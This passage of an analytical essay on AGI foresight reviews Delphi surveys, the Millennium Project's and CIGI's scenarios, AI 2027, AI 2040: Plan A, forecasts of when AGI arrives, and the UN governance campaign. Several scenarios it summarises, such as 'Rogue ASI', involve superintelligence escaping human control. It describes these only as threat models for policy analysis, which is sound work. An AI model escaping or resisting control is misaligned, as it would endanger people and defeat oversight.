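A defender of the study could reply that a Delphi collects options and reasons, and that these criticisms treat it as an opinion poll. On this view, whether 42% or 47% of participants liked a model matters little as long as legislators can read the strongest objections to it before they write a law.

The comments support this defence. A proposal to make users keep a log of an AGI's decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, drew approval but also a warning that logs would invade privacy. As an alternative model, one participant favoured the system for medicines, in which the producer must test a product and report the results, and regulators can withdraw the licence if harm appears later. Another wanted a UN agency to act only where citizens and states could not regulate themselves. The Project considered these suggestions too rich to condense and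 printed them at length.

But a study that collects ideas still depends on who takes part. Because so few participants came from Africa or India, some objections and proposals may be missing altogether, which is a bigger problem than inaccurate percentages. The Project also features percentages prominently in its summary and uses them to rank the models, which encourages readers to treat the study as a poll.

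It is harder to establish whether reading other people's answers improved anyone's judgement. Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individuals' separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. That review predates the Real-Time Delphi and concerns questions with a right answer. The method can also fail badly. The experts in RAND's early forecasts anticipated organ transplants and automatic translation, but also expected controlled fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars.

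Most of the AGI survey cannot be tested in a similar way, because no future event will show whether a UN agency "should" include ethicists among its managers. Researchers could still check whether the discussion changed people's views by comparing each participant's first score with their last. The Phase 2 report contains only the final results, not the number of people who returned or revised a score.

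## What have scenarios of AGI added?

In its Delphi survey, the Millennium Project asked participants to rate rules for AGI, but did not ask what would happen if governments ignored them. Scenario writers try to answer that kind of question, and have described how AGI could affect war, crime and employment. They also disagree about how long AGI would exist before superintelligence followed, a disagreement the survey did not capture. Their scenarios are not evidence of when AGI will arrive or which future is most likely.

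### Building a set of scenarios

A team usually begins by choosing the few uncertainties that would change the future most. It lists a few possible results for each, combines them in every way, and discards combinations that make no sense. It then writes an account of each remaining future and checks how well a policy would work in all of them.

A simple set of scenarios for 2035 could combine two uncertainties, how capable AI becomes and how far states cooperate. If AI either stays narrow or becomes AGI, and the main powers either sign a treaty limiting advanced AI or don't, there are four possible futures.

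One scenario combines a strict treaty on AGI with AI that never gets beyond narrow tools. The treaty could be the reason AI stayed narrow. A team might discard this combination too quickly because governments would be unlikely to accept a strict treaty if AI never got beyond narrow tools, but the team would then lose the only scenario in which prevention worked.

The team can now test policies, such as these two:

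| Future in 2035 | Protecting power grids from cyber attack | Training inspectors for AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, no treaty | Useful against criminals and hostile states | Mostly wasted |
| Narrow AI, treaty | Useful against criminals and hostile states | Essential for checking that nobody breaks the limit |
| AGI, no treaty | Useful, but perhaps not enough | Useful at home, but with no access abroad |
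| AGI, treaty | Useful, but perhaps not enough | Essential for checking that everyone obeys the rules |

Protecting the grid helps in every scenario, so a government can start without deciding which one to expect. The inspectors would be useful only if there is a treaty or AGI is developed.

A third uncertainty with three outcomes would turn the four futures into twelve. Few people would read all twelve stories, so teams write up only some of them, and what they leave out can affect the conclusions as much as anything they write.

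### Work and technology in 2050

The Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) describes three versions of the world in 2050. AGI appears in all three, and they differ mainly in how well governments prepare for it.

"It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag" continues the trends of the 2010s. A research race in the 2020s leads to AGI in the 2030s. The AGI rewrites its own code and soon learns almost anything much faster than people can, so retraining programmes fall behind and unemployment rises. Governments turn to guaranteed incomes, which most countries can afford only from the mid-2030s, once new technology has cut the cost of living. By 2050 the world has 6 billion workers: 2 billion employees, 2 billion self-employed, 1 billion in the informal economy, and 1 billion unemployed or between jobs.

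Other global risks persist in this future, and AI worsens one of them, biological risk, by helping people design new organisms. Some of these escape from laboratories, and bioterrorists use others to kill at least 25 million people over 20 years. Organised crime manipulates governments, and rising seas force millions of people to move. The State of the Future Index nevertheless forecasts an improvement of 3% a year.

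The other two futures are simpler, according to The Millennium Project's one-paragraph summaries. In "Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair", governments don't anticipate AGI and have no plan when unemployment soars, and political order breaks down. In "If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy", governments prepare early, phase in basic incomes and encourage self-employment. AGI then leaves people free to choose their own work.

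In these scenarios, whether the future is good or bad depends on whether governments prepare early. No scenario shows governments preparing well and failing anyway, or preparing for an AGI that never arrives. The scenarios are therefore a persuasive argument for planning ahead, but they cannot help a finance ministry judge what a basic income would cost if AGI arrived fifty years late.

The Millennium Project used the scenarios mainly to prompt discussion. It says several hundred futurists and other experts reviewed each draft. Participants in some 30 national workshops then discussed what their countries should do, and the Project condensed hundreds of suggestions into 93 actions for a panel to rate by feasibility and effectiveness. It is hard to know how many of these actions the workshops would have proposed without the scenarios.

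The stories also show how the Project's thinking has changed. In the "Mixed Bag" future, countries settle a dispute over regulation in the early 2030s by creating an online system instead of a new international bureaucracy. The system gives everyone up-to-date scientific information and relies on openness to discourage abuse. Describing this system in a scenario did not necessarily mean endorsing it, but by 2024 the Project was recommending a UN agency and national licensing for AGI.

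Moritz von Stetten of the Project's German Node has reread the scenarios with AGI in mind. According to The Millennium Project's *Anticipating AGI and the Future of Work* (2026), he thinks AGI could make the self-actualising economy possible, but only with early and effective regulation. Without it, he expects AGI to worsen inequality and global insecurity. His paper thus connects the Project's older scenarios about work with its newer campaign for a UN agency.

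### Five scenarios of AGI governance

In July 2024 The Millennium Project (2024) announced that five authors had begun drafting scenarios of AGI governance to 2035. In August 2026 it published the scenarios, which it says range "from failure to success", in its book on AGI. Glenn, one of the five, believes that success depends on the conditions in which AGI starts out. He warns in the project's press release that "there may be no second chance" if people get those conditions wrong.

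His co-authors are Ben Goertzel, the futurist David Wood, José Cordeiro, and Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO. When the drafting began in 2024, Cordeiro led the Project's Ibero-American network, everyone else except Goertzel also held a post in the Project or one of its Nodes, and Goertzel is trying to build AGI. The group therefore contains no obvious sceptic. The press release presents the scenarios as ways the transition to AGI could go well or badly, and does not mention a future without AGI by 2035.

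Goertzel and Wood disagree sharply about controlling advanced AI worldwide. Goertzel told the Project in Phase 1 that governments should not attempt it. Wood, who helped write the questions for that phase and conducted some of the interviews, now puts a worldwide pause ahead of governing AGI as it arrives. The pause would cover any new kind of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, and would last until people have good reason to be confident that AGI will be beneficial. *The Oligarch Control Problem*, on his blog dw2 (2025), adds that the few people who own near-AGI systems could endanger everyone else before superintelligence exists. Wood argues that they need not be bad people, because fear of one another would push them to put their own security first.

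Such differences should make the scenarios more varied than a single team's, but they also make them harder to compare. If one author attributed success to a central authority and another described success without one, the difference might reflect the authors' convictions more than anything about AGI. Teams that vary a fixed list of uncertainties have less of this problem, because the same people write every scenario and hold their other assumptions constant.

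The Millennium Project is planning more scenarios. *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* reports that the Project found little research on AGI's social effects beyond unemployment. A new Real-Time Delphi on the subject is open until 31 December 2026, and national workshops will discuss scenarios based on its results (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*).

### Thirty futures cut to five

Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota followed the standard method closely in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report on the Canadian government's 2025 workshop. Their employer, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), was the other host. They considered three uncertainties about 2030. AI's capability had five possible outcomes, from a stall to superintelligence. People could either control the systems reliably or not. The leading developers could be many, two or one. This gives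 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, of which about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry discussed five:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, and more controllable | Cyber attacks, bioterrorism, cheap autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Arms races, weaker nuclear deterrence, accidents in critical systems |
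| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Permanent worldwide tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction |

None of the five scenarios has AI stop advancing at AGI, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that stage would be brief. Once developers had one system as able as a human expert, they could run many copies day and night at much higher speeds, and superintelligence would soon follow. In the Millennium Project's "Mixed Bag" future, by contrast, AGI arrives in the 2030s and people in 2050 are still worrying about superintelligence.

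The disagreement has large consequences for policy. If AGI lasts for years, governments can study it and correct their mistakes before they face anything more powerful, but if it lasts for weeks, an agency founded after its arrival would be too late. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's argument about copies is plausible. However, in their own "Precarious Precipice" future, AI greatly speeds up AI research, but progress does not take off because the remaining problems also become harder. Something similar could happen after AGI, which is a reason to doubt their argument.

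Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they consider it highly unlikely on such a short timescale, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. As a result, superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but that share is not an estimate of its probability.

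They also recommend policies for each scenario separately, and some of these policies conflict. Under "Hypercompetition", they suggest bringing AI companies under democratic state control before the companies become strong enough to control the state. But they also list nationalisation as something that could put a single developer far ahead of everyone else, which is how "Hyperpower" begins. Similarly, good computer security keeps thieves from stealing an advanced model but also helps the leading developer stay ahead. A government would discover such conflicts only by testing each policy against all five futures.

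Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider how a monopoly on superintelligence might be kept in check. They doubt that even the constitution of an established democracy could restrain a faction that controlled both the army and the most powerful AI. They suggest that an international body including rival military powers might do better, because its members could threaten to retaliate against anyone who seized the system. This is a serious answer to the danger of tyranny, but it would depend on a balance of military power that the superintelligence itself might upset.

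The scenarios connect AI mostly with crime, terrorism and war. Natural pandemics, environmental crises and economic crises appear in a list of other variables that readers may add. Readers therefore learn little from the scenarios about whether AGI would make climate change easier or harder to deal with.

### Futures in which AI disappoints

"AI Stall" is the disappointing future in the Canadian set. Cass-Beggs and da Mota regard it as unrealistic and use it to separate the effects of spreading today's AI from those of inventing something better. The economy still changes quickly in this scenario, because businesses can access AI over the internet far faster than earlier factories could convert to electricity. Criminals and terrorists also benefit, since defenders are slow to adopt the same tools. So even people who expect AI progress to stop soon have good reason to spend money on cyber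 security.

CFG also considers the possibility that AI progress will disappoint. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. In the first, "The Plateau", progress levels off and companies turn to narrower systems built for particular uses. Each scenario splits into two paths, giving ten endings. This is useful because a government cannot choose how hard AI research turns out to be, but it may be able to influence which path follows.

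AGI arrives in every Work/Technology 2050 scenario. Governments that read only those scenarios could easily build institutions for AGI without asking what the institutions would do if it didn't arrive.

### *AI 2027* and its sequel

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published *AI 2027*, a single dated storyline rather than a set of alternatives. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian science site Qubit, describes it as a month-by-month forecast of the race to build AI that surpasses people. It has two endings, one in which humanity completely loses control of its machines and one in which a few chief executives and politicians hold more power than anyone in history. When the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI, he was prepared to forfeit about $2 million in shares so that he could criticise the company.

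Readers can check the story against events because it has dates. The "Mixed Bag" scenario, by contrast, was never a forecast. It includes a devastating world recession in 2021, caused by a failure to learn from the financial crisis of 2008. The real recession came in 2020 and was caused by a pandemic.

Grading a storyline still takes judgement. Suppose it contains ten events, each with a 90% chance of happening on time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The story will probably be wrong as a whole even though nine of its ten events should come true. It can be more informative to grade its pace. If the story allows twelve months for an advance that actually takes eighteen, progress is running at two-thirds of the expected speed, and the later events may be delayed rather than impossible. (These numbers are invented.)

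A forecast can also turn out wrong because people heeded it as a warning. Wood (2024), in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, told four stories about the transition to AGI and hoped that all but one would be "self-blocking prophecies", which people would read and then prevent. If *AI 2027* had led governments to slow AI down, a strict grader would have marked it wrong, even though its writers might have wanted that effect. This doesn't excuse every failed prediction, since a writer who claims that a warning worked should be able to point to someone who changed course because of it.

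The AI Futures Project took a different approach in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what governments should do. The Japanese technology site ITmedia summarises the plan in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development openly. For most of the 2030s, the consortium holds AI at the level of top human experts while researchers learn to make it reliably honest and to verify that it is safe. AI is allowed to develop into superintelligence only from 2040.

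Plan A suggests a third view of how long AGI might last. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AGI to become superintelligence almost at once, while in the Millennium Project's "Mixed Bag" future it lasts many years. In Plan A it lasts about a decade because governments prolong it. If they can do that, the length of the transition depends on policy as well as technology, and an agreement to extend it may be more valuable than any particular rule for AGI.

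The plan's exact figures make it easier to question. By 2035, AI does about 85% of the work and every American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year. For about 340 million people, that comes to $340 trillion a year, more than ten times current annual US output. Even if the government paid out all of that output, the economy would have to grow more than tenfold in nine years. The dividend is deliberate, since the plan assumes growth of about 100% a year by 2035, but readers who don't believe such growth is possible have a specific reason to reject this part of the scenario.

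The AI Futures Project also describes what could happen without the plan. Countries that feared domination by a rival might sabotage its data centres, launch cyber attacks or go to war before it could deploy superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that companies would slow down by themselves. At a recent talk, he polled about 100 people, some 40% of whom worked for leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, but many of those present knew the companies from the inside.

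### Why vivid detail can mislead

Adding detail to a story can make it more believable, but not more probable. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, the chance that a single company builds it in secret by then cannot exceed 30%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the mistake in a 1983 study. They asked one group of people at a forecasting conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and so made it easier to imagine. The study tested single sentences, but a scenario of several pages supplies many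 more such reasons.

Scenario writers usually reply that they assign no probabilities and so cannot exaggerate them. CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive", and Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside and consider what would follow from each future. Reading several incompatible scenarios may also keep readers from overestimating the likelihood of any one, because a person who finds "Rogue ASI" convincing then has to take "AI Stall" seriously. A single storyline such as *AI 2027* offers less protection against this error.

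Advice to prepare still depends on probabilities. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5%. That is reasonable given the stakes, but it would not be if the chance were one in a billion.

The earlier example of the inspectors raises the same difficulty. Suppose that training them costs $10 million, and that they would be worth $100 million if countries agreed to pause AGI development and nothing otherwise. The training is worthwhile if the chance of a pause is above 10%. On dw2, Wood puts that chance at about two-thirds, though he stresses that his figures are rough. One of his readers put it at 1%. Both could find a story about a successful pause coherent, but the expected value of the inspectors would be about $67 million on Wood's estimate and $1 million on his reader's.

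## When do foresight groups expect AGI?

The Millennium Project and the Club of Rome have both published statements that AGI is possible, or even likely, within this decade. Answers from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The estimates differ partly because people use "AGI" to mean different systems, and partly because they disagree about whether AI will keep improving as fast as it has recently.

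### A forecast from 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts when there would be "a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". Theodore Gordon, who later developed the State of the Future Index, was then a consultant to RAND, where Olaf Helmer worked. By "comprehends" they meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, and it did not have to do anything else.

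The study was a classic Delphi, with four questionnaires about two months apart and a separate panel for each of six subjects, including automation, space and war. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, 35 of them from RAND. On average, 14 or 15 members of each panel completed each round, so the forecast about IQ tests is probably based on about that many opinions.

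Most of the automation panel thought the machine was at least 20 years away. A minority expected it sooner because they thought researchers would have solved problems such as general pattern recognition by then. Gordon and Helmer graphed the panel's median without printing the year, but their description of the world in 2000 includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

No computer in 2000 could have passed such a test. Today's language models, which can read text and images, come much closer to passing. But even a perfect score would not make a model AGI under the Millennium Project's 2024 definition, which includes conditions about autonomy and code.

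The 1964 panels expected some changes too soon and others too late. They expected a permanent base on the moon by 1984, but they didn't expect the world's population to reach 8 billion until 2100. It was already 7.8 billion when Bauman (2020) looked back at the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* The study therefore doesn't show that experts always expect change too soon.

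Another item suggests that a forecast date can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first gave a median of 2050 for drugs that control personality. After Gordon and Helmer reworded the item to ask about widespread, socially accepted use, the median fell to 2000, then to 1983 a round later. Gordon and Helmer were unsure whether the new wording had caused the change, partly because different people had answered in different rounds.

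In a talk in the late 1950s, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, some thirty years after his deadline. Since the event he predicted did eventually happen, his example gives more reason to distrust precise dates for AGI than to think AGI impossible.

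### What the Millennium Project and the Club of Rome have written

The Millennium Project's Delphi survey did not ask for dates, so the project's dates come from other experts' published views or the judgement of its own staff. The project reports that one participant, Boris Grozdanoff, gave an unprompted 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, which would be by the end of 2029.

The Club of Rome's dates for AGI come from two of its documents from March 2026: the *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, whose signatories want the UN to hold a special session on AGI, and the accompanying press release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session*.

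The table lists the main statements, with the years they imply:

| Date | Statement | Years implied | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI is 10 to 15 years away | 2031–36 | Some people's, reported by the Millennium Project |
| April 2024 | AGI could exist in 3 to 5 years | 2027–29 | "Many AGI experts", reported by The Millennium Project |
| September 2024 | AGI could arrive within this decade | By about 2030 | The Millennium Project's own |
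| November 2025 | Humanity will face an intelligence greater than its own, possibly within 5 to 10 years | 2030–35 | Glenn's own, in an article for the Club of Rome |
| March 2026 | Early forms of AGI have already been announced, and more advanced forms are most likely within this decade | Now for early forms, by about 2030 for advanced ones | The signatories' own, though they credit the journal *Nature* with the announcement (Club of Rome) |
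| March 2026 | AGI "is arriving now" | 2026 | Paul Shrivastava's own, as co-president of the Club of Rome |
| May 2026 | Early AGI may exist already, and AGI that improves itself could follow in 2 to 5 years | Now for early AGI, 2028–31 for the self-improving kind | Some people's on early AGI, Glenn's own on the rest |

Most of these statements are weaker than they look. "Could arrive within this decade" would be true even if the chance were 10%, and the absence of AGI in 2031 would not prove it false. The signatories of the open letter made a stronger claim when they wrote "most likely", which implies a chance above 50%.

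The Club's statements also add little independent support to the Millennium Project's, because Glenn signed the open letter and the press release quotes him alongside Shrivastava.

### Did the evidence change, or the definition?

Between 2021 and 2024, the dates the Millennium Project reported for AGI moved from the 2030s to the late 2020s. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in those years and could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier systems, which was a good reason to expect AGI sooner.

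The claim in March 2026 that AGI had already begun to arrive stems largely from a change of definition. In his November 2025 article for the Club of Rome, Glenn defined AGI as able to edit its own code and so become "recursively more intelligent". Four months later, he and the other signatories described AGI as able to solve novel problems at least as well as people, and expected only "more advanced forms" to rewrite their code. A system that cannot rewrite its own code could therefore count as AGI under the later definition, though not under the earlier one.

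It is fairer to compare dates for the same kind of system. In April 2024, the experts cited by The Millennium Project thought that AGI able to edit its own code could exist between 2027 and 2029. In May 2026, Glenn wrote that such a system, by then called "mid AGI", could arrive between 2028 and 2031. The date for self-rewriting AI therefore became slightly later, while the headline moved from "3 to 5 years" to "now". The two estimates are rough and come from different people, so they do not show that self-rewriting AI has become more distant, nor do they support the idea that it is arriving sooner than people expected in 2024.

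The groups cite some evidence. The Club of Rome's signatories write that large technology companies expect to invest $650 billion in AGI. Glenn's slides note that OpenAI's Sam Altman has moved his estimate from 2030 to 2028. The spending is evidence that companies are trying hard to build more capable AI, but not of how much work remains. Altman knows about models that the public has not seen, but he also benefits if investors believe that AGI is near.

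### What forecasters expect

Surveys that ask everyone the same question avoid some of these problems. The most detailed recent one is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. One way to qualify was to finish in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

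Under the institute's definition, AGI arrives when a company sells an AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that outperformed lawyers and programmers but not air traffic controllers would not qualify. In a footnote, the institute describes the event as AI outperforming the best people at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of performance but allows more exceptions, because the system need not qualify in every occupation.

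The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. A panellist who expects her colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than her own estimate of its arrival. Readers commenting on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* previously objected to how it presented answers to another question that also involved predicting other people's judgements, and the institute revised its report.

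Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives a much earlier date. In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 users was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the site's definition too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too loose because it doesn't require a system to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights. The review also suggests that the people who answer are probably unusually interested in AI.

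In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same definition, according to 80,000 Hours. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so the difference between their forecast and the current Metaculus forecast could be due to new evidence as well as to who took part.

The AI Futures Project set its scenario *AI 2027* only two years after publication, though its writers could, without contradiction, think a later date for AGI was more likely.

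Past surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how far to trust such forecasts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that 352 experts gave in a 2016 survey. They had correctly expected that AI would be writing high school history essays by about 2023. Only one of the forecasts it checked fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then be better than people at the video game Angry Birds, and it was not. The article gives a less favorable assessment after examining a second survey, from 2022. Even a good record on such narrow tasks would be limited evidence about AGI, which requires a single system to do very many tasks.

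The clearest evidence that forecasters have changed their minds comes from another of the institute's questions. In 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale from the statistician Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A new definition cannot explain the rise, because the question and the people were the same. But the rise was small, and the question was about AI's importance, not the date of AGI.

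### From a conditional date to a probability

Newspapers could easily report the institute's result as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert saw a 20% chance that it would not. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore lower than 50%:

chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it arrives before 2100

= 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if the chance rises steadily between those years, AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057.

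The result is approximate because the institute published medians for the panel, and multiplying two medians does not usually give the median of the products. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if it arrives | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2035 | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

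The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 is 80% and its median date is 2050, as in the real survey. Halving 80%, because 2050 is the median date, gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the median of the panellists' own overall chances by then is only 25%. For a different panel with the same two medians, it could be higher than 40%. The institute could find the survey's actual figure by calculating each person's overall chance and then taking the median.

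These figures still differ greatly from those of the foresight groups. The Club of Rome's signatories think advanced AGI is "most likely" by about 2030, while the panel's answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. The two forecasts define the event differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. An AI system might rewrite its own code before it could outperform professionals in every office job, but someone who expects self-improving AGI by 2030 would probably expect it to master most office work soon afterwards.

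### Why some dates are early and others late

Forecasts of AGI can differ by years because of how it is defined, even when forecasters agree about the technology. In a Delphi study, Firschein et al. (1973) asked AI experts for two dates for each product, one for a prototype and one for its commercial introduction. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a product on sale at a limited cost. If a laboratory built an AGI in 2032 that cost a hundred times as much as human workers, it would immediately meet a definition that required only a prototype, but it would not meet the institute's until its price fell.

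People also disagree about how far to trust measured trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take human experts. When the institute's survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this length to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and to 8 hours by 2030.

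Together, these answers imply a sharp slowdown. The figure would double about every seven months as it rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then only about every 34 months as it rises to 8 hours by the middle of 2030. The medians may come from different people, so perhaps few experts hold exactly this view. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

The experts' forecast for 2026 already looks too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly the level the experts expected for December. This supports people who trust the trend, at least in the short run. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because METR tests software tasks, and a system that completes them may still do badly at negotiating a contract or managing staff.

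The data cannot show whether the METR trend will continue for another ten years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. The paper is about whether AGI would transform society, but its argument also applies to when AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks that technologies usually run into unexpected obstacles will expect the trend to slow, while someone who thinks that researchers usually get around them will expect it to continue.

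AI might also speed up its own development. Open Philanthropy's review notes that, as early as 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good seems to have predicted an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AGI requires as much progress as researchers would make in 20 years at today's pace. If AI doubles the pace after five years and doubles it again after ten, researchers reach AGI in just over 11 years. But AI may be unable to speed up some work, such as building data centres or waiting for experiments to finish. If that work accounts for three-quarters of the time, reaching AGI takes just over 16 years, even if AI does everything else instantly after five years. Two people could therefore agree about what AI can do now and how far it has to go, but give dates five years apart.

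### Should governments prepare under either date?

Foresight groups often say that the exact date of AGI matters little, because institutions take so long to build that governments should start now anyway. In its 2024 summary, The Millennium Project argued that people should begin creating national and international governance immediately because AGI could arrive within this decade. Shrivastava similarly argues in the Club of Rome's press release that much less time is left to act once a threat is undeniable.

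How long institutions take to set up depends on what they have to do. The open letter's signatories expected the UN's new scientific panel on AI to need several months to organise itself and a full year to produce its first results. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a common model for an AGI agency, opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency most of its inspection work, did not take effect until 1970.

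Suppose an effective AGI agency would take ten years to set up. If governments started in 2026, it would be ready in 2036, and on the institute's figures the chance of AGI arriving first would be below 20%. If they started in 2036, it would be ready in 2046, and the chance would be about 33%. Waiting ten years would thus raise the chance by at least 13 percentage points. So even someone who expects AGI in the 2050s has a reason to favor starting early, provided the first steps are cheap.

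The argument is weaker for people who expect AGI soon. If Glenn is right that self-improving AGI could arrive between 2028 and 2031, an agency that took ten years to build would be at least five years late. It might still be useful, but only if AGI had not already escaped control. An early date is therefore a better argument for measures that existing regulators could introduce within a year or two than for a new international agency.

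Starting too early also has drawbacks. A government that believed Gordon and Helmer's panel in 1964 might have created an agency to regulate high-IQ machines before 2000. The agency would have written its rules for 1960s computers and probably had to rewrite them several times before any such machine existed. Governments could make the same mistake today if AGI turns out to work very differently from language models.

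The 1964 panel also worried about unemployment from automation, and it rated retraining displaced workers as desirable and very likely. The panel expected a machine that could pass an IQ test much too early, but the value of retraining depended less on the date, because it would also have helped people who lost their jobs to the simpler machines of the following decades.

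## Should AGI come before other global risks?

Jerome Glenn and his fellow campaigners argue that AGI needs its own international attention now. Their reasoning supports that claim better than it supports the title of his 2025 *Horizons* article, which called AGI the world's top priority. Ranking AGI first would require comparing it with nuclear war and climate change, which their texts barely do. The UN has since begun serious work on AI, including the danger of losing control of it. But it has created nothing specifically for AGI, and the General Assembly appears not to have called the special session that Glenn wants.

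### Four premises

The fullest statement of the argument is the May 2025 report of the expert panel that Glenn chaired for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA). Its Spanish edition is UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*. Glenn's article for The Club of Rome follows the same reasoning, which comes down to four premises:

1. AGI could arrive within this decade.
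2. It could cause a catastrophe without anyone misusing it.
3. The harm could be irreversible, because people who lost control of AGI might never regain it.
4. No international body is responsible for AGI, since existing resolutions, laws and treaties deal with narrower AI.

The panel adds that governments need years to build national and international systems of governance, and concludes that the General Assembly should start immediately.

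These premises are cautious, since the panel's members agreed only that AGI was possible this decade. Glenn goes further in his article, calling it "inevitable" that humanity will lose control without regulation. He gives no evidence for this claim, but the argument holds without it, because a modest chance of a permanent catastrophe is enough to justify preparing for one.

None of the premises is about any other risk. Nuclear war could begin this week, possibly because of a false alarm, and some of the harm would be permanent. It meets every condition on the list except the last, because treaties and an international agency already deal with nuclear weapons. So by this argument, AGI differs from nuclear war mainly in how little anyone is doing about it. That is a good reason to put additional diplomatic effort into AGI, but it doesn't make AGI the greater danger.

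### Two letters and a report

The campaign at the UN began on 9 September 2024 with the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), addressed to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. The letter had 230 signatories from politics, business and universities. The World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation helped to organise it. The signatories wanted a special session of the Assembly to set up a "committee of the willing", which would draft a UN convention on AI. The convention would have one section on narrow AI and another on AGI, and could lead to an agency for all kinds of AI.

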